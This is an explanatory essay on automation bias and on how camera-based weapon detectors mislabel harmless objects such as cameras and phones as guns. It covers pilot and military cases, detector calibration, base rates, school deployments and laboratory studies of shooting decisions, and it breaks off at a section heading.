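# Automation bias and wrong weapon labels in high-pressure decisions

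## What automation bias is, and how a label can be wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than its reliability and the other available evidence justify. Psychologists described it among pilots in the 1990s, and researchers have since found it in medicine and missile defence. It now matters for decisions about guns, because soldiers, police officers and school staff work with software that searches camera images for weapons. The US military's Maven Smart System uses computer vision to help identify targets. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that US Central Command reportedly used the system extensively in the war against Iran, to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of the hours or days it once took.

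Suppose a gunner in a vehicle is watching a screen when a person at the side of the road raises a camera. The software draws a box around the camera and labels it "rifle". The gunner has a few seconds to decide whether to fire.

The software in the scene is vision AI, which detects objects in an image, draws a box around each and names it. It is also a decision-support system, meaning a system that informs or advises a person who makes the final decision. The label "rifle" comes with a number called the confidence score. A score of 0.87 means the label has an 87% chance of being right only if the detector is well calibrated, so that about 87 of every 100 labels with that score are correct. A gunner's trust can also be well calibrated, which means it matches how reliable the system really is.

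Someone also has to choose an alert threshold, the confidence score above which the detector raises an alert. A low threshold catches more rifles, which reduces misses (real weapons that go unreported), but it also flags more cameras, which increases false alarms (reports of a weapon where there is none). Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, depends partly on the base rate, which is how often real weapons occur among everything the detector examines. The base rate may be very low on a street full of phones and cameras. If a detector raises twenty alerts in a day and five concern real weapons, its precision is 25%, regardless of the confidence scores it gave them.

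Before firing, the gunner must also follow the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when soldiers may use force. These require positive identification, a set standard of certainty about the target. A label is at most one piece of evidence towards meeting that standard, because even when the label "rifle" is correct, the person holding the rifle may be an ally.

### Four combinations of object and label

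The object is a camera or a rifle, and the label is right or wrong. "Ignoring" the label here means judging the object by sight, and that judgment can also be wrong.

| Object | Label | If the gunner follows the label | If the gunner ignores the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | "Camera" (right) | Holds fire on an unarmed person | May take the camera for a rifle and shoot |
| Camera | "Rifle" (wrong, a false alarm) | May shoot an unarmed person | Holds fire, if the camera is recognisable |
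| Rifle | "Rifle" (right) | Treats the person as armed and can respond in time | May overlook the rifle and come under fire |
| Rifle | "Camera", or no label (wrong, a miss) | Takes no action against an armed person | Can still spot the rifle and respond |

Shooting because of the false "rifle" label is a commission error, which means acting on a wrong machine output. Overlooking a real rifle because no alert appeared is an omission error, which means failing to act because the machine gave no warning. A rifle labelled "camera" is harder to classify, because the gunner does have an output to follow, but following it means doing nothing. For someone waiting for a weapon alert, that label works much like no alert, so the mistake belongs with the omission errors.

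The gunner does not see the table. A false "rifle" label looks the same on the screen as a true one, and only the image, the surroundings and the system's past record can help the gunner tell them apart. A gunner who distrusted every alert would spare the photographer but also ignore the warning about the real gunman. Researchers in Australia have since tested people on this choice with cameras, rifles and wrong labels. In Baltimore County, Maryland, a false gun alert brought armed police to a school.

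### Where the concept comes from

In 1992, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues put pilots through a simulated engine fire in which an automated checklist recommended shutting down the wrong engine. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, *Philosophy & Technology*, 2026) reports that three quarters of these pilots complied, while a quarter of the pilots with a traditional checklist made the same error. Mosier and the psychologist Linda Skitka developed the idea of automation bias through the decade. *Automation Bias*, their study with colleagues of pilots in computerised cockpits, defined it as the omission and commission errors that result when people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", relying on the cue instead of looking for themselves. Some of the pilots in that study also "remembered" expected cues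 that had never appeared.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a false message announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of fire were available. Almost all of them shut down an engine anyway, although they later stated on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

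Such results left open whether people would have missed just as much without the machine. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested this, and *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, gives the details. Eighty students, working one at a time, used a joystick to keep a symbol aligned with a moving target, which demanded most of their attention. At the same time, they watched a map and a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone. There were 100 such events over eight trials, each lasting eight minutes and twenty seconds.

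Half the students also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told them that the aid was not completely reliable but that the gauges and map were always accurate. The aid worked on 88 events. It gave no prompt on six others, and on another six its recommendation contradicted the gauges or map.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). The aided group also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives (about 65%), and nearly a quarter of the group followed all six. The 65% figure has no comparison group because students without the aid did not receive these directives.

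Later writers tend to remember these numbers, but the aid also helped considerably. Over all 100 events, students with the aid gave more correct responses than students without it (88.67 against 83.68). They got about eleven more right on the events where the aid worked and about six fewer on the events where it failed. That trade-off is reasonable for button presses but may be very bad where a single commission error kills a photographer, so we can't judge from overall accuracy alone whether a weapon detector helps.

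The students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%. Of the attitudes measured, the feeling that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the task correlated most strongly with following wrong directives (0.66 among 39 people). A questionnaire filled in afterwards cannot show that this feeling caused the errors, but the result fits Skitka's explanation to Aviation Today that people take mental short cuts and make less effort when they share a job, even with a computer. She added that many people treat the computer as an authority.

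### When following a wrong label is not bias

The students' errors were easy to classify because they had instruments they knew were always right. No gunner has such instruments, and nothing on the screen in the opening scene is known to be that reliable. If the object is a grey smear at long range, the software has a good record, and nothing available to the gunner contradicts the label "rifle", a gunner who believes the label may be wrong without being biased. Even without bias, so little evidence may well fall short of positive identification.

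Jovchevski and colleagues count an error as automation bias only if the person had access to evidence against the machine's output. Evidence counts as accessible only if a person with the expertise the role requires could, with their best effort, recognise it as contradictory. A second camera feed three menus away is not accessible if opening it would take longer than the decision allows.

They apply the test to Lavender, a system the Israeli military used to produce lists of potential targets in Gaza. Some accounts describe analysts approving names after checking them for a few seconds. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if the analysts had no reasonable chance to verify the names, the resulting deaths were caused by wrongful use of the system and should not be attributed to automation bias. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions made in seconds are probably incorrect,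 and attribute the outcomes to the confidence levels that commanders accepted. Both explanations shift responsibility from the analysts to the people who set the pace and the confidence threshold.

Incentives can lead people to defer to a machine even when they don't overtrust it. A gunner might follow a doubtful label because overriding it would mean taking the blame alone. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which Canadian judges and lawyers preferred to use risk-assessment software because it lowered their own professional risk, even though many of them did not think it especially reliable.

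Automation bias is harder to measure than it looks. Suppose that 10 of 100 gunners fire at a camera when no label appears, and 30 of 100 fire when the label reads "rifle". The label accounts for about 20 of the 30 shootings, and the other 10 were ordinary human error. Not all of those 20 show bias, because a careful person should give some weight to a system that is usually right. To judge whether the gunners relied on the label too much, an experimenter has to know how reliable the labels were and how clear the picture was.

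Complacency is related to automation bias. It means reduced monitoring, as when a gunner stops scanning the road between alerts because the software is scanning it. Parasuraman and Manzey, in their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that complacency arises when several tasks compete for attention, that it affects both experts and beginners, and that simple practice does not eliminate it. It can lead directly to an omission error. It differs from automation bias because a person can be complacent about a machine that gives no advice, and a fully alert person can still give a label too much weight.

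Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, the rejection of machine advice that is right, or better than one's own judgement. In the scene, the gunner would show it by dismissing a correct "rifle" label after seeing the software mislabel an umbrella the day before. Someone strongly biased towards a machine cannot also be averse to it, but Kahn and colleagues point out that someone free of automation bias is not necessarily averse and may be using the system well. Their example of rejection is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own wrong judgement instead.

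*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) contrasts the Vincennes case with the US Army's Patriot missile system, whose crews tended to trust the machine. In the 2003 Iraq War, Patriot crews acted on its threat classifications and shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. A rule to trust the system less might have saved those three, but it would have been the wrong lesson for the Vincennes.

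### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows a machine's cue, or relies on the absence of one, without consulting accessible evidence to the contrary. In the strong form, the person has attended to that evidence and still follows the machine. Two gunners who fire at the same camera because of the same wrong label can therefore be showing different forms of the bias.

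In the weak case, the gunner reads the label "rifle" and fires without checking the picture, although there was time to look and the picture was sharp enough to show a lens and a neck strap. In the strong case, the gunner sees the lens and the strap, thinks "camera", and fires anyway because the software labelled the object a rifle. Jovchevski and colleagues treat the first as negligence and the second as a surrender of judgement by someone whose duty was to exercise it.

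An earlier experiment suggests how often each occurs. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, had 88 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. At the end of the session the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. Eleven students accepted it, and the experimenters immediately stopped the simulation to ask what each had checked. Six had not opened all the readings they needed. Of the five who had, one knew that the readings contradicted the aid but could give no clear reason for following it, and four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of those four recalled a normal gas flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, when the flow was much lower.

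Those four don't fit neatly into either type. They went through the steps of checking but didn't notice the contradiction, so they seem closer to the weak form. A gunner could likewise look at the lens while already thinking "rifle" and not notice the mismatch. By this count, strong bias looks rare, at one case in eleven, though eleven people are too few to support a rate.

Better evidence for the strong form comes from a study of pathologists by Rosbach and colleagues, which Jovchevski and colleagues discuss. Twenty-eight experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assisted estimates, about 7%, they abandoned a correct initial judgement to follow wrong advice. Yielding may have been sensible if they were unsure of themselves, but Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is miscalibrated when it exceeds what the system's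 performance warrants, however unsure the person feels. They also describe a loan officer who knows that a scoring system handles a certain kind of applicant badly but still defers to it for such an applicant.

The reply works for the loan officer, who had a specific reason for doubt, but it is less convincing for the pathologists. In another 29 estimates they yielded in the same way and their accuracy improved, so calling only the 38 failures biased means judging the decision by its outcome. The case against the pathologists is that yielding hurt them somewhat more often than it helped.

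An investigator with only a record of the label and the shot could not tell whether the gunner showed weak bias, showed strong bias, or made an honest mistake. The investigator would also need to know what the image showed at that moment, whether the gunner looked at it, and what the gunner thought the object was before the label appeared.

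## How image recognition comes to label a harmless object a weapon

The label "rifle" on the gunner's screen is the result of a series of calculations, and an error can occur at any step. Much of the published research concerns security cameras, because companies sell software that searches video from schools, hospitals and transit stations for guns.

### From video frame to label

An object detector usually processes camera footage one frame at a time. It computes patterns such as edges and textures from the pixels and uses them to propose boxes where an object may be. It then scores each box for every class on a fixed list, such as "handgun", "knife" and "person". Two-stage detectors propose the boxes first and then classify them, while one-stage detectors such as the YOLO family do both in a single pass. Yellapragada, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CCTV-Gun*, consider two-stage detectors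 generally more accurate and better suited to small objects.

Suppose the box around the photographer's camera scores 0.87 for "rifle" and 0.04 for "handgun". If the alert threshold is 0.60, the detector labels the box "rifle" and discards any box whose best score is below that. According to *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), a study of how detectors handle unfamiliar objects, the usual threshold is the one that gives the best average result on test images resembling the training set. Choosing the threshold this way ignores whether a false alarm would do more harm than a miss.

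A phone can resemble a pistol for a single frame as a hand turns, so some systems require consistent results across several frames. The weapon detector in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) applies a second, stricter score filter and then checks for confirmation over several frames. *Real-Time Threat Detection from Surveillance Cameras using Machine Learning* (2026) describes a system that stores frames in a buffer and uses a second model, which handles both images and text, to assess the context and write a report.

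A detector that mislabels a phone held steadily at an awkward angle is likely to repeat the mistake in the next two frames, because the phone looks much the same in all three. If errors instead occurred at random, once in every 100 frames, three given frames in a row would all be wrong only once in a million times.

Commercial systems add human reviewers. Omnilert, a Virginia company that sells gun detection to schools, has its own monitoring staff review alerts that meet a set threshold before sending them to school security, as Matthews explains in *What is Omnilalert?* (2026). The notification can include video and an enlarged image of the suspected weapon. Enlarging the image makes the object easier to see but adds no detail that the camera missed. The reviewers may also have little time. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* gives a reported time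 of less than five seconds for the whole process, from capturing the image through human validation to sending officers.

### Small, blurred and half-hidden objects

To compare detectors, Yellapragada and colleagues built a shared benchmark from three sets of security-camera images. Two sets showed acted scenes, and the third came from recordings of real robberies and shootings. The average handgun measured 16 pixels in the real footage, compared with 25 and 47 in the acted sets. The holder's hand often covered the grip, leaving only the barrel visible as a thin rectangle with almost no texture.

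Five detectors were scored by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and summarises, over all thresholds, how well a detector finds real handguns while keeping false ones out. When trained and tested on images from the same set, the detectors scored between 87 and 92 for the clearer acted scenes and between 43 and 57 for the real crimes. When the same five were trained on the acted scenes alone and tested on the real crimes, their scores fell to between 3.7 and 11.7.

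Those detectors are several years old, and newer ones trained on more images probably do better. The 2026 detector with the multi-frame check found 90.2% of the weapons in 2,191 test images, and 94.3% of its detections were correct. But the researchers held those images back from their own collection, so this test resembles the easier of the two in *CCTV-Gun*. It doesn't show how the detector would perform in a new building with different cameras and lighting.

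Changed conditions seem to cause misses more than false alarms. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) discusses an experiment in which Oksuz and colleagues trained a detector and fixed its threshold on one collection of driving scenes, then tested it on another. Most of its errors were missed objects. This evidence suggests that a gunner working at dusk has at least as much reason to worry about missing labels as about wrong ones.

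Objects that resemble weapons are a more specific source of false alarms. Yellapragada and colleagues looked separately at the 29 test images from the clearer acted set that contained phones and similar objects. The sample is small, but all five detectors' scores dropped by 17 to 20 points. In the other acted set, where the confusing objects included knives and torches, four of the five scores barely changed, though all were already below 50.

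Researchers have tried to compensate for poor images by also using body posture. *Handgun detection using combined human pose and weapon appearance*, a 2020 paper, describes a detector that examines the regions around people's hands and combines the object's appearance with the person's pose. This helps it detect guns obscured by distance, darkness or a hand, and it removes false alarms in parts of the picture where nobody is holding anything. It can't remove all false alarms, because people hold many other things the way they hold a gun, and the paper names phones, keys and wallets as likely sources of error.

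The false alert in Baltimore County may have involved such a cue. Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that Omnilert's system had flagged the position of a student's hand while he held an item, as WMAR reported in *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. That finding is equally consistent with a detector designed to use pose and with one that associates hands with the weapon label because a hand surrounds nearly every gun in its training pictures.

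### When the right name is not on the list

A detector can only give an object a name from its list. *FindMeIfYouCan* explains that when an object is not on the list, the detector can make two errors. It can ignore an object that may matter, or it can give the object a familiar name with a score above the threshold. *Open-Set Object Detection By Aligning Known Class Representations* (2024) shows examples of the second error. A standard detector labelled a goat "cow", and other detectors labelled a giraffe "cow", "sheep", "dog" or "horse".

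If a detector's only labels are "rifle", "handgun" and "person", none of them fits a camera with a long lens, so the detector should draw no box around it. Training teaches a detector to leave the background and other objects unmarked, but how well it does so depends on the range of objects in the training pictures. In *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school*, Musa reports that Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union told CNN such systems have mistaken broomsticks for rifles and rulers for knives. Undark also reports that a clarinet was mistaken for a weapon.

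An obvious remedy is to add harmless objects to the list of labels. *Intelligent Image Sensing for Crime Analysis* (2025) describes an experiment with six handheld objects (pistol, knife, smartphone, banknote, purse and card), in which a method designed to separate them reduced false alarms. This works for objects someone thought to include, but none of the six is a camera, so the gunner's problem would remain.

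Newer detectors accept typed descriptions instead of a fixed list of objects, so a user can add "camera with long lens" without retraining the detector. However, their scores can depend on the wording. In tests on plants, *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (2026) found that the same object could score 0.78 under one wording and 0.15 under another. With a threshold of 0.5, only the first wording would trigger an alert. The study gives no comparable figures for weapons, but anyone who types "gun" into such a system should also test "firearm" and "pistol".

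### What a score of 0.9 means

Training adjusts a detector to separate the classes in its training images, but does not ensure that labels with a score of 0.9 are right nine times in ten. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a survey of safety methods, notes that modern neural networks tend to be overconfident.

Researchers measure the mismatch with the detection expected calibration error, or D-ECE. *Cal-DETR* (2023) sets out the procedure. The researcher sorts the detections into groups, or bins, by score. In each bin, the researcher takes the gap between the average score and the precision. The last step is to average the gaps, giving each bin a weight proportional to its number of detections:

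D-ECE = Σ (detections in bin ÷ all detections) × |precision in bin − average score in bin|

In an invented example, a detector makes 100 detections. Sixty have an average confidence score of 0.90, but only 45 of them are correct, so their precision is 75% and the gap between score and precision is 0.15. The other 40 have an average score of 0.60 and 22 are correct, so their precision is 55% and the gap is 0.05. The detection expected calibration error (D-ECE) weights each gap by its share of the detections, which gives 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. For a gunner who sees only the high-scoring labels, the scores would overstate precision by 0.15.

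The size of the error varies greatly between detectors. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) measured it on driving scenes. The YOLO detectors had errors of 0.03 or less in all weathers, while DETR, a transformer-based detector, had an error of 0.44 in clear weather and 0.58 at night. Errors that large make the confidence score beside a label close to useless as a probability.

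A low average calibration error can hide poor calibration among the high scores that raise alerts. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out that detectors produce many boxes with scores near zero. Nearly all of those boxes are wrong, as their scores imply, so they can pull the average error down. The review also notes that a missed object has no score, so a detector could be perfectly calibrated and still overlook half the guns.

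Calibration can also vary within a single image. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) found that calibration error grew as bounding boxes approached the edge of the image. A confidence score of 0.9 may therefore deserve less trust for an object near the edge than for one in the centre.

Developers can recalibrate a detector by comparing its scores with the truth on a set of labelled images and adjusting the scores, so that 0.90 becomes 0.75 in the example above. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) explains that the usual techniques assume those images resemble the ones the detector will process in use, and that recalibration is difficult without labelled images from the new setting. A school will rarely have footage of real guns in its own corridors. Better scores also don't make the detector better at finding objects. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*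 cites a test on foggy street scenes in which recalibration improved the scores, but the detector still placed boxes less accurately because of the fog.

### Why most alerts can be false

The rarity of guns causes a separate problem, even for an excellent detector. As an invented example, suppose a camera network records 10 million objects passing its cameras, five of which are real guns. The detector catches 99% of guns and raises a false alarm for one in every 10,000 harmless objects.

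- Real guns reported: 5 × 0.99 = 4.95
- False alarms: 9,999,995 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 1,000
- Precision: 4.95 ÷ 1,004.95 ≈ 0.5%

About 995 of every 1,000 alerts are false, even though the detector correctly classifies 99.99% of harmless objects. Ten million sightings is a plausible number. Matthews reports that Baltimore County connected its system to more than 7,000 cameras, which would reach that total with about 1,400 sightings each.

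Even if the system caught every gun, its precision (the share of alerts that are real) would stay at about 0.5%. Raising it depends on lowering the false-alarm rate, which would have to fall to about one in two million before half the alerts were real.

Adding a reviewer who rejects 98% of the false alarms and passes 95% of the true ones leaves about 20 false alerts and 4.7 true ones. Precision rises sharply, to about 19%, but a police officer who receives an alert would still find no gun about four times in five. The reviewer also stops some true alerts, so the share of guns that go unreported rises from 1% to about 6%. These figures assume that the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. If both tend to mistake the same objects, such as a blurred phone, for guns, more than 20 false alerts will get through.

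By the same arithmetic, a detector's precision in the laboratory is a poor guide to its precision in a school. In the test of the 2026 weapon detector, 444 of the 2,191 images showed no weapon. If each of the other 1,747 showed exactly one, the published figures imply about 95 false detections, or one for every 23 images. That rate is tolerable when four images in five contain a weapon, but in a school corridor, where almost none do, it would produce false detections all day. The stricter filter and the multi-frame check would have to remove nearly all of them.

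### Moving the threshold

A half-covered pistol may get a lower weapon score than a phone held at an angle that makes it look like a gun, so no alert threshold separates every gun from every harmless object. The table continues the invented example but leaves out the reviewer.

| Alert threshold | Real guns missed, per 100 | False alarms in 10 million sightings | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Fewer than 1 | 10,000 | 0.05% |
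| 0.5 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.5% |
| 0.7 | 10 | 100 | 4% |
| 0.9 | 40 | 10 | 23% |

Which threshold is best depends on how much harm each kind of error does and on whether an alert leads to a second look or an armed response. Maria Lungu and Steven Johnson, who study how police departments use AI, write in The Conversation that vendors or agencies often set these thresholds quietly, although the setting affects when police action begins.

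Finding the last few weapons tends to bring the most false alarms. The 2026 weapon detector kept its precision close to 100% until it was finding about 90% of the weapons, and beyond that point precision dropped. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) suggests why. It set thresholds so that two camera-based detectors would catch 95% of images showing fire or smoke. Some of the images they missed could not be caught at any threshold, so a very strict target added many false alarms, including from fog, clouds and a warm wall lamp, without catching those images.

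The fire detectors also met their overall target but fell short on the hardest category. They caught at least 99% of images with both fire and smoke, but only about 91 to 92% of those with smoke alone, which is often the first sign of a fire. Similarly, a gun detector could catch 95% of weapons in a test by finding every rifle carried in the open, yet miss many pistols in half-closed hands.

A school district in Utica, New York, faced this trade-off with Evolv's walk-through scanners, which use sensors instead of cameras. After the scanners missed a knife that a student then used in a stabbing, the district raised their sensitivity. Gizmodo reported in *School's AI Gun Detector Failed to Detect Gun in Nashville School Shooting* that the false alarm rate doubled, according to the Federal Trade Commission.

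### What is known about gun detectors in use

On 22 January 2025 a 17-year-old student fired ten shots in 17 seconds in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. He killed a 16-year-old student, wounded another and then killed himself. Omnilert's gun detection was active and connected to the school's cameras, but it raised no alert for his pistol.

The explanations differ slightly. District officials told CNN that he was too far from the cameras, while Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, said the gun was not visible and the system had not malfunctioned. In a later statement to Undark, the company said nobody had brandished the weapon in view of "cameras running visual gun detection" and that it now recommends enabling detection on all eligible cameras. The statement leaves open whether a camera without the software had the gun in view. Gizmodo reports that the system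 detected the guns of arriving police officers, which suggests the software was working where it had a clear picture.

If the gun was out of view, the miss isn't evidence of the detector's accuracy, and no alert threshold would have prevented it. A published detection rate is usually the share of visible guns detected in a set of test images, but a school needs to know what share of all guns brought into the building would be detected, including those in bags and jackets. WTVF reports that a student injured in the cafeteria shooting sued Omnilert and the installer in May 2026, alleging that the technology had failed to detect the handgun before the first shots.

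Independent field tests are hard to find. In one, the school district EUSD had officers carry guns past its cameras early one morning. Its *Omnilert Gun Detection Test Performed 08/31/2022* records no detections from one car-park camera, although an officer held up his weapon well within the advertised range. A second car-park camera produced two detections while an officer walked about with a rifle for a considerable time, both after the light had improved. An indoor camera produced seven, many fewer than the tester had expected.

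The tester excused one miss because the officer was standing where the camera recorded only about 20 pixels per foot. At that distance an eight-inch handgun would span about 13 pixels, slightly less than the average in the real crime footage of *CCTV-Gun*. The test is four years old and took place on one morning. It did not count the opportunities for detection, so it gives no miss rate, and it did not examine false alarms. It confirms that light and distance, which cause problems for detectors in research, also caused problems for a commercial product.

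The totals that companies publish don't show how accurate these systems are either. ZeroEyes, a competitor of Omnilert, said that it had sent clients about 4,000 alerts in 2026 and that more than 160 led to police apprehensions, according to KTNV's *Las Vegas private school adds AI gun detection technology to campus security*. That rate of about 4% doesn't measure the system's precision, because an alert can be correct without leading to an apprehension, and people had already reviewed and approved these alerts. The company also told Undark that it had identified more than 1,000 "fake and real guns", but that total doesn't show how many guns it missed.

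Public bodies have struggled to get better figures. The National Urban Security Technology Laboratory, a US federal laboratory, assessed ZeroEyes in 2023, and its evaluators complained that the company had supplied no accuracy data, Gizmodo reports. The Maryland Center for School Safety (MCSS) is now running a two-year study of weapon detection in schools, but MCSS's *Interim Report 2025* (2025) states that its published reports will leave out specific information about individual schools and school systems. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University who has studied the limits of visual weapon detection, told Undark that the algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint, but that "we don't know yet how successful or valid" they are in the real world.

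## How people mistake objects for weapons when time is short

People mistake harmless objects for weapons even without misleading software. James, James and Vila (2016) describe Fachner and Carter's analysis of "threat perception failures", police shootings in which the officer wrongly believed the suspect was armed, for instance because a phone looked like a gun. Psychologists have measured this error since about 2001, mostly to find out whether a suspect's race affects it.

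### Guns, tools and cameras in the laboratory

In the psychologist Keith Payne's weapon identification task (2001), participants see a Black or White face for a fifth of a second, then a gun or a hand tool that they have to identify quickly. Payne's participants recognised guns faster and more accurately after a Black face than after a White one. In a dissertation on the task, Laukenmann reports that researchers have reliably replicated the effect of race but still disagree about the mental process behind it.

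In *Best laid plans* (2002), Payne, Lambert and Jacoby found that stereotypes influenced participants' answers more when they had to respond quickly. They attributed this to participants being worse at telling the objects apart when rushed. Drawing attention to race also increased the bias, even when participants were trying not to use race.

Naming an object is very different from firing at a person, so Correll, Park and colleagues (2002), in *The Police Officer's Dilemma*, built a simple video game that simulated the decision to shoot. Players saw a series of empty scenes, such as parks and station halls, until a man holding an object appeared in one. They had to press "shoot" if the object was a gun (a revolver or pistol) and "don't shoot" if it was harmless (a drinks can, phone, wallet or camera).

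Players gained 10 points for shooting an armed man and 5 for not shooting an unarmed one. They lost 20 for shooting an unarmed man and 40 for failing to shoot an armed one. The scoring favoured shooting, since a player who always shot would have averaged −5 points and one who never shot would have averaged −17.5. Correll and colleagues chose these scores to roughly imitate the position of a police officer, for whom missing a gun may be fatal.

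In the first experiment, 40 students had 850 milliseconds to respond. In the second, a new group had 630 milliseconds, and the analysis covered 39 members of that group.

| Error | 850 ms | 630 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Shot an unarmed White man | 6.2% | 12.0% |
| Shot an unarmed Black man | 7.3% | 16.5% |
| Did not shoot an armed White man | 3.5% | 12.3% |
| Did not shoot an armed Black man | 2.0% | 7.4% |

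Errors rose from about 5% to 12% overall. The deadline probably explains most of the rise, although the second group also played for money and faced a much larger penalty for answering late. The percentages combine all four harmless objects, so they give no separate rate for the camera.

Correll and colleagues removed six pictures from the main analysis of their second experiment because so many students got them wrong. More than 90% of the students shot the unarmed man in one of them. In another, a stripe on a man's shorts could pass for a gun because of where his arm was. With all the pictures included, the racial difference in shooting unarmed men was no longer statistically significant. A gunner in the street can't exclude such scenes, and average error rates are a poor guide to the risk of a mistake in one.

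### Seeing badly and demanding too little evidence

Someone may shoot a photographer because the camera looks like a rifle, or because they will fire at even a faint resemblance. Signal detection theory separates these causes. It assumes that every target gives an impression of threat, that armed targets give stronger impressions on average, and that the impressions overlap with those from unarmed targets. A person fires when the impression passes a cut-off.

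The theory describes each person with two numbers. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the person tells armed from unarmed targets. The criterion, written c, is the position of the cut-off. It is zero for someone who favours neither answer and negative for someone who shoots on less evidence.

d′ = z(share of armed targets shot) − z(share of unarmed targets shot)

c = −½ × [z(share of armed targets shot) + z(share of unarmed targets shot)]

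Here z converts a share into a distance on the normal curve, in standard deviations. Suppose one gunner shoots 88% of armed targets and 12% of unarmed ones, which gives a d′ of 2.35 and a c of 0. A second shoots 93% and 19%, which gives the same d′ but a c of −0.30. They are equally good at recognising rifles, but the second has a lower cut-off for shooting and so shoots more photographers and overlooks fewer gunmen.

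With the 630-millisecond limit, Correll and colleagues found almost identical sensitivity for White and Black targets (2.47 and 2.48) but different criteria (0.03 and −0.24). Sensitivity had been about 3.3 in the experiment with the longer limit. Students were no worse at seeing what a Black man was holding, but they needed less evidence to shoot him. A false "rifle" label could lower a gunner's criterion as the target's race did here. The gunner would still be as able to tell rifles from other objects, but would fire at objects that looked less like a rifle.

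### How a deadline gives expectation more weight

Signal detection theory treats an impression as if it formed all at once, but a real one builds up over some tenths of a second. Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac (2018), in *How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot*, used the drift diffusion model, which describes that build-up. In the model, a person starts with some leaning, gathers noisy evidence, and decides once the total reaches a threshold for shooting or for holding fire. The drift rate is the speed at which evidence builds. The model also allows for time spent on things other than weighing evidence, such as moving a finger.

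In an invented example, a gunner's judgement is scored from 0 ("hold fire") to 100 ("shoot"). A neutral gunner starts at 50, and one who expects a rifle starts at 65. The object is a camera, and looking at it lowers the score by an average of 10 points every tenth of a second. If the gunner who expects a rifle must choose after one tenth of a second, he is at 55 and still leans towards firing. After three tenths, he is at 35 and leans towards holding fire. His expectation and view are the same in both cases, but the shorter deadline gives him less time to see that the object is a camera.

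Expectation can also change how a person interprets the evidence. If the expectant gunner sees the camera's long lens as a possible barrel, the total may fall by only 4 points every tenth of a second. After three tenths it would be 53, still on the side of firing, so this gunner would need more time to decide against it.

Earlier experiments that Johnson and colleagues cite support parts of this account. Blurring the guns slowed the build-up of evidence, and giving people more time to respond led them to gather more evidence before deciding.

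### What changes with police officers

Most of the participants so far were students. Johnson and colleagues gave the shooter task to 102 students and 51 police officers, with a 650-millisecond time limit, and the officers made fewer errors (15.1% against 21.2%). In the model, this difference came mainly from officers being better at distinguishing the objects. Officers also took 53 milliseconds longer to respond on average, mostly because of slower processes outside the decision itself, possibly including hand movement.

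Studies conflict on whether race affects police officers' decisions to shoot. In a 2007 study by Correll and colleagues, which Johnson and colleagues review, officers showed racial bias in their response times but not in whom they shot. Sim and colleagues (2013) found bias in the decisions of officers who regularly dealt with gang crime involving minorities. Johnson and colleagues found that officers who had no advance information leaned slightly towards shooting Black targets, but their caution largely cancelled this out. These officers shot unarmed Black men 1.8 percentage points more often than unarmed White men, a difference that was not statistically significant.

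James, James and Vila argue that tests in which people press buttons in response to pictures reveal little about behaviour on patrol. According to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's summary, the officers they tested in a realistic simulator were less likely to shoot unarmed Black suspects than unarmed White ones, the opposite of the usual effect. Other researchers published a rejoinder in January 2017.

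Pleskac, Cesario and colleagues found a different result in a larger simulator study, *Modeling Police Officers' Deadly Force Decisions in an Immersive Shooting Simulator*, which tested 659 Milwaukee officers with realistic handguns and filmed scenes. In one scene, a driver at a traffic stop reached into his car and pulled out either a phone or a gun. Officers mistakenly shot unarmed Black suspects more often than White ones, but only when the suspects were not antagonistic. The researchers had not expected this pattern. They reached the same conclusion in 81 of 100 simulated repeats of the study, but the simulations were based on the study's own estimates, so they cannot replace a new experiment.

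When officers fired in these scenes, they fired an average of 5.2 shots at armed suspects and 2.0 at unarmed ones. Some officers may have stopped shooting once they recognised the phone or wallet. Armed suspects also fired back, which would have prolonged the shooting whatever the officers had recognised.

### When officers hear beforehand what a person is holding

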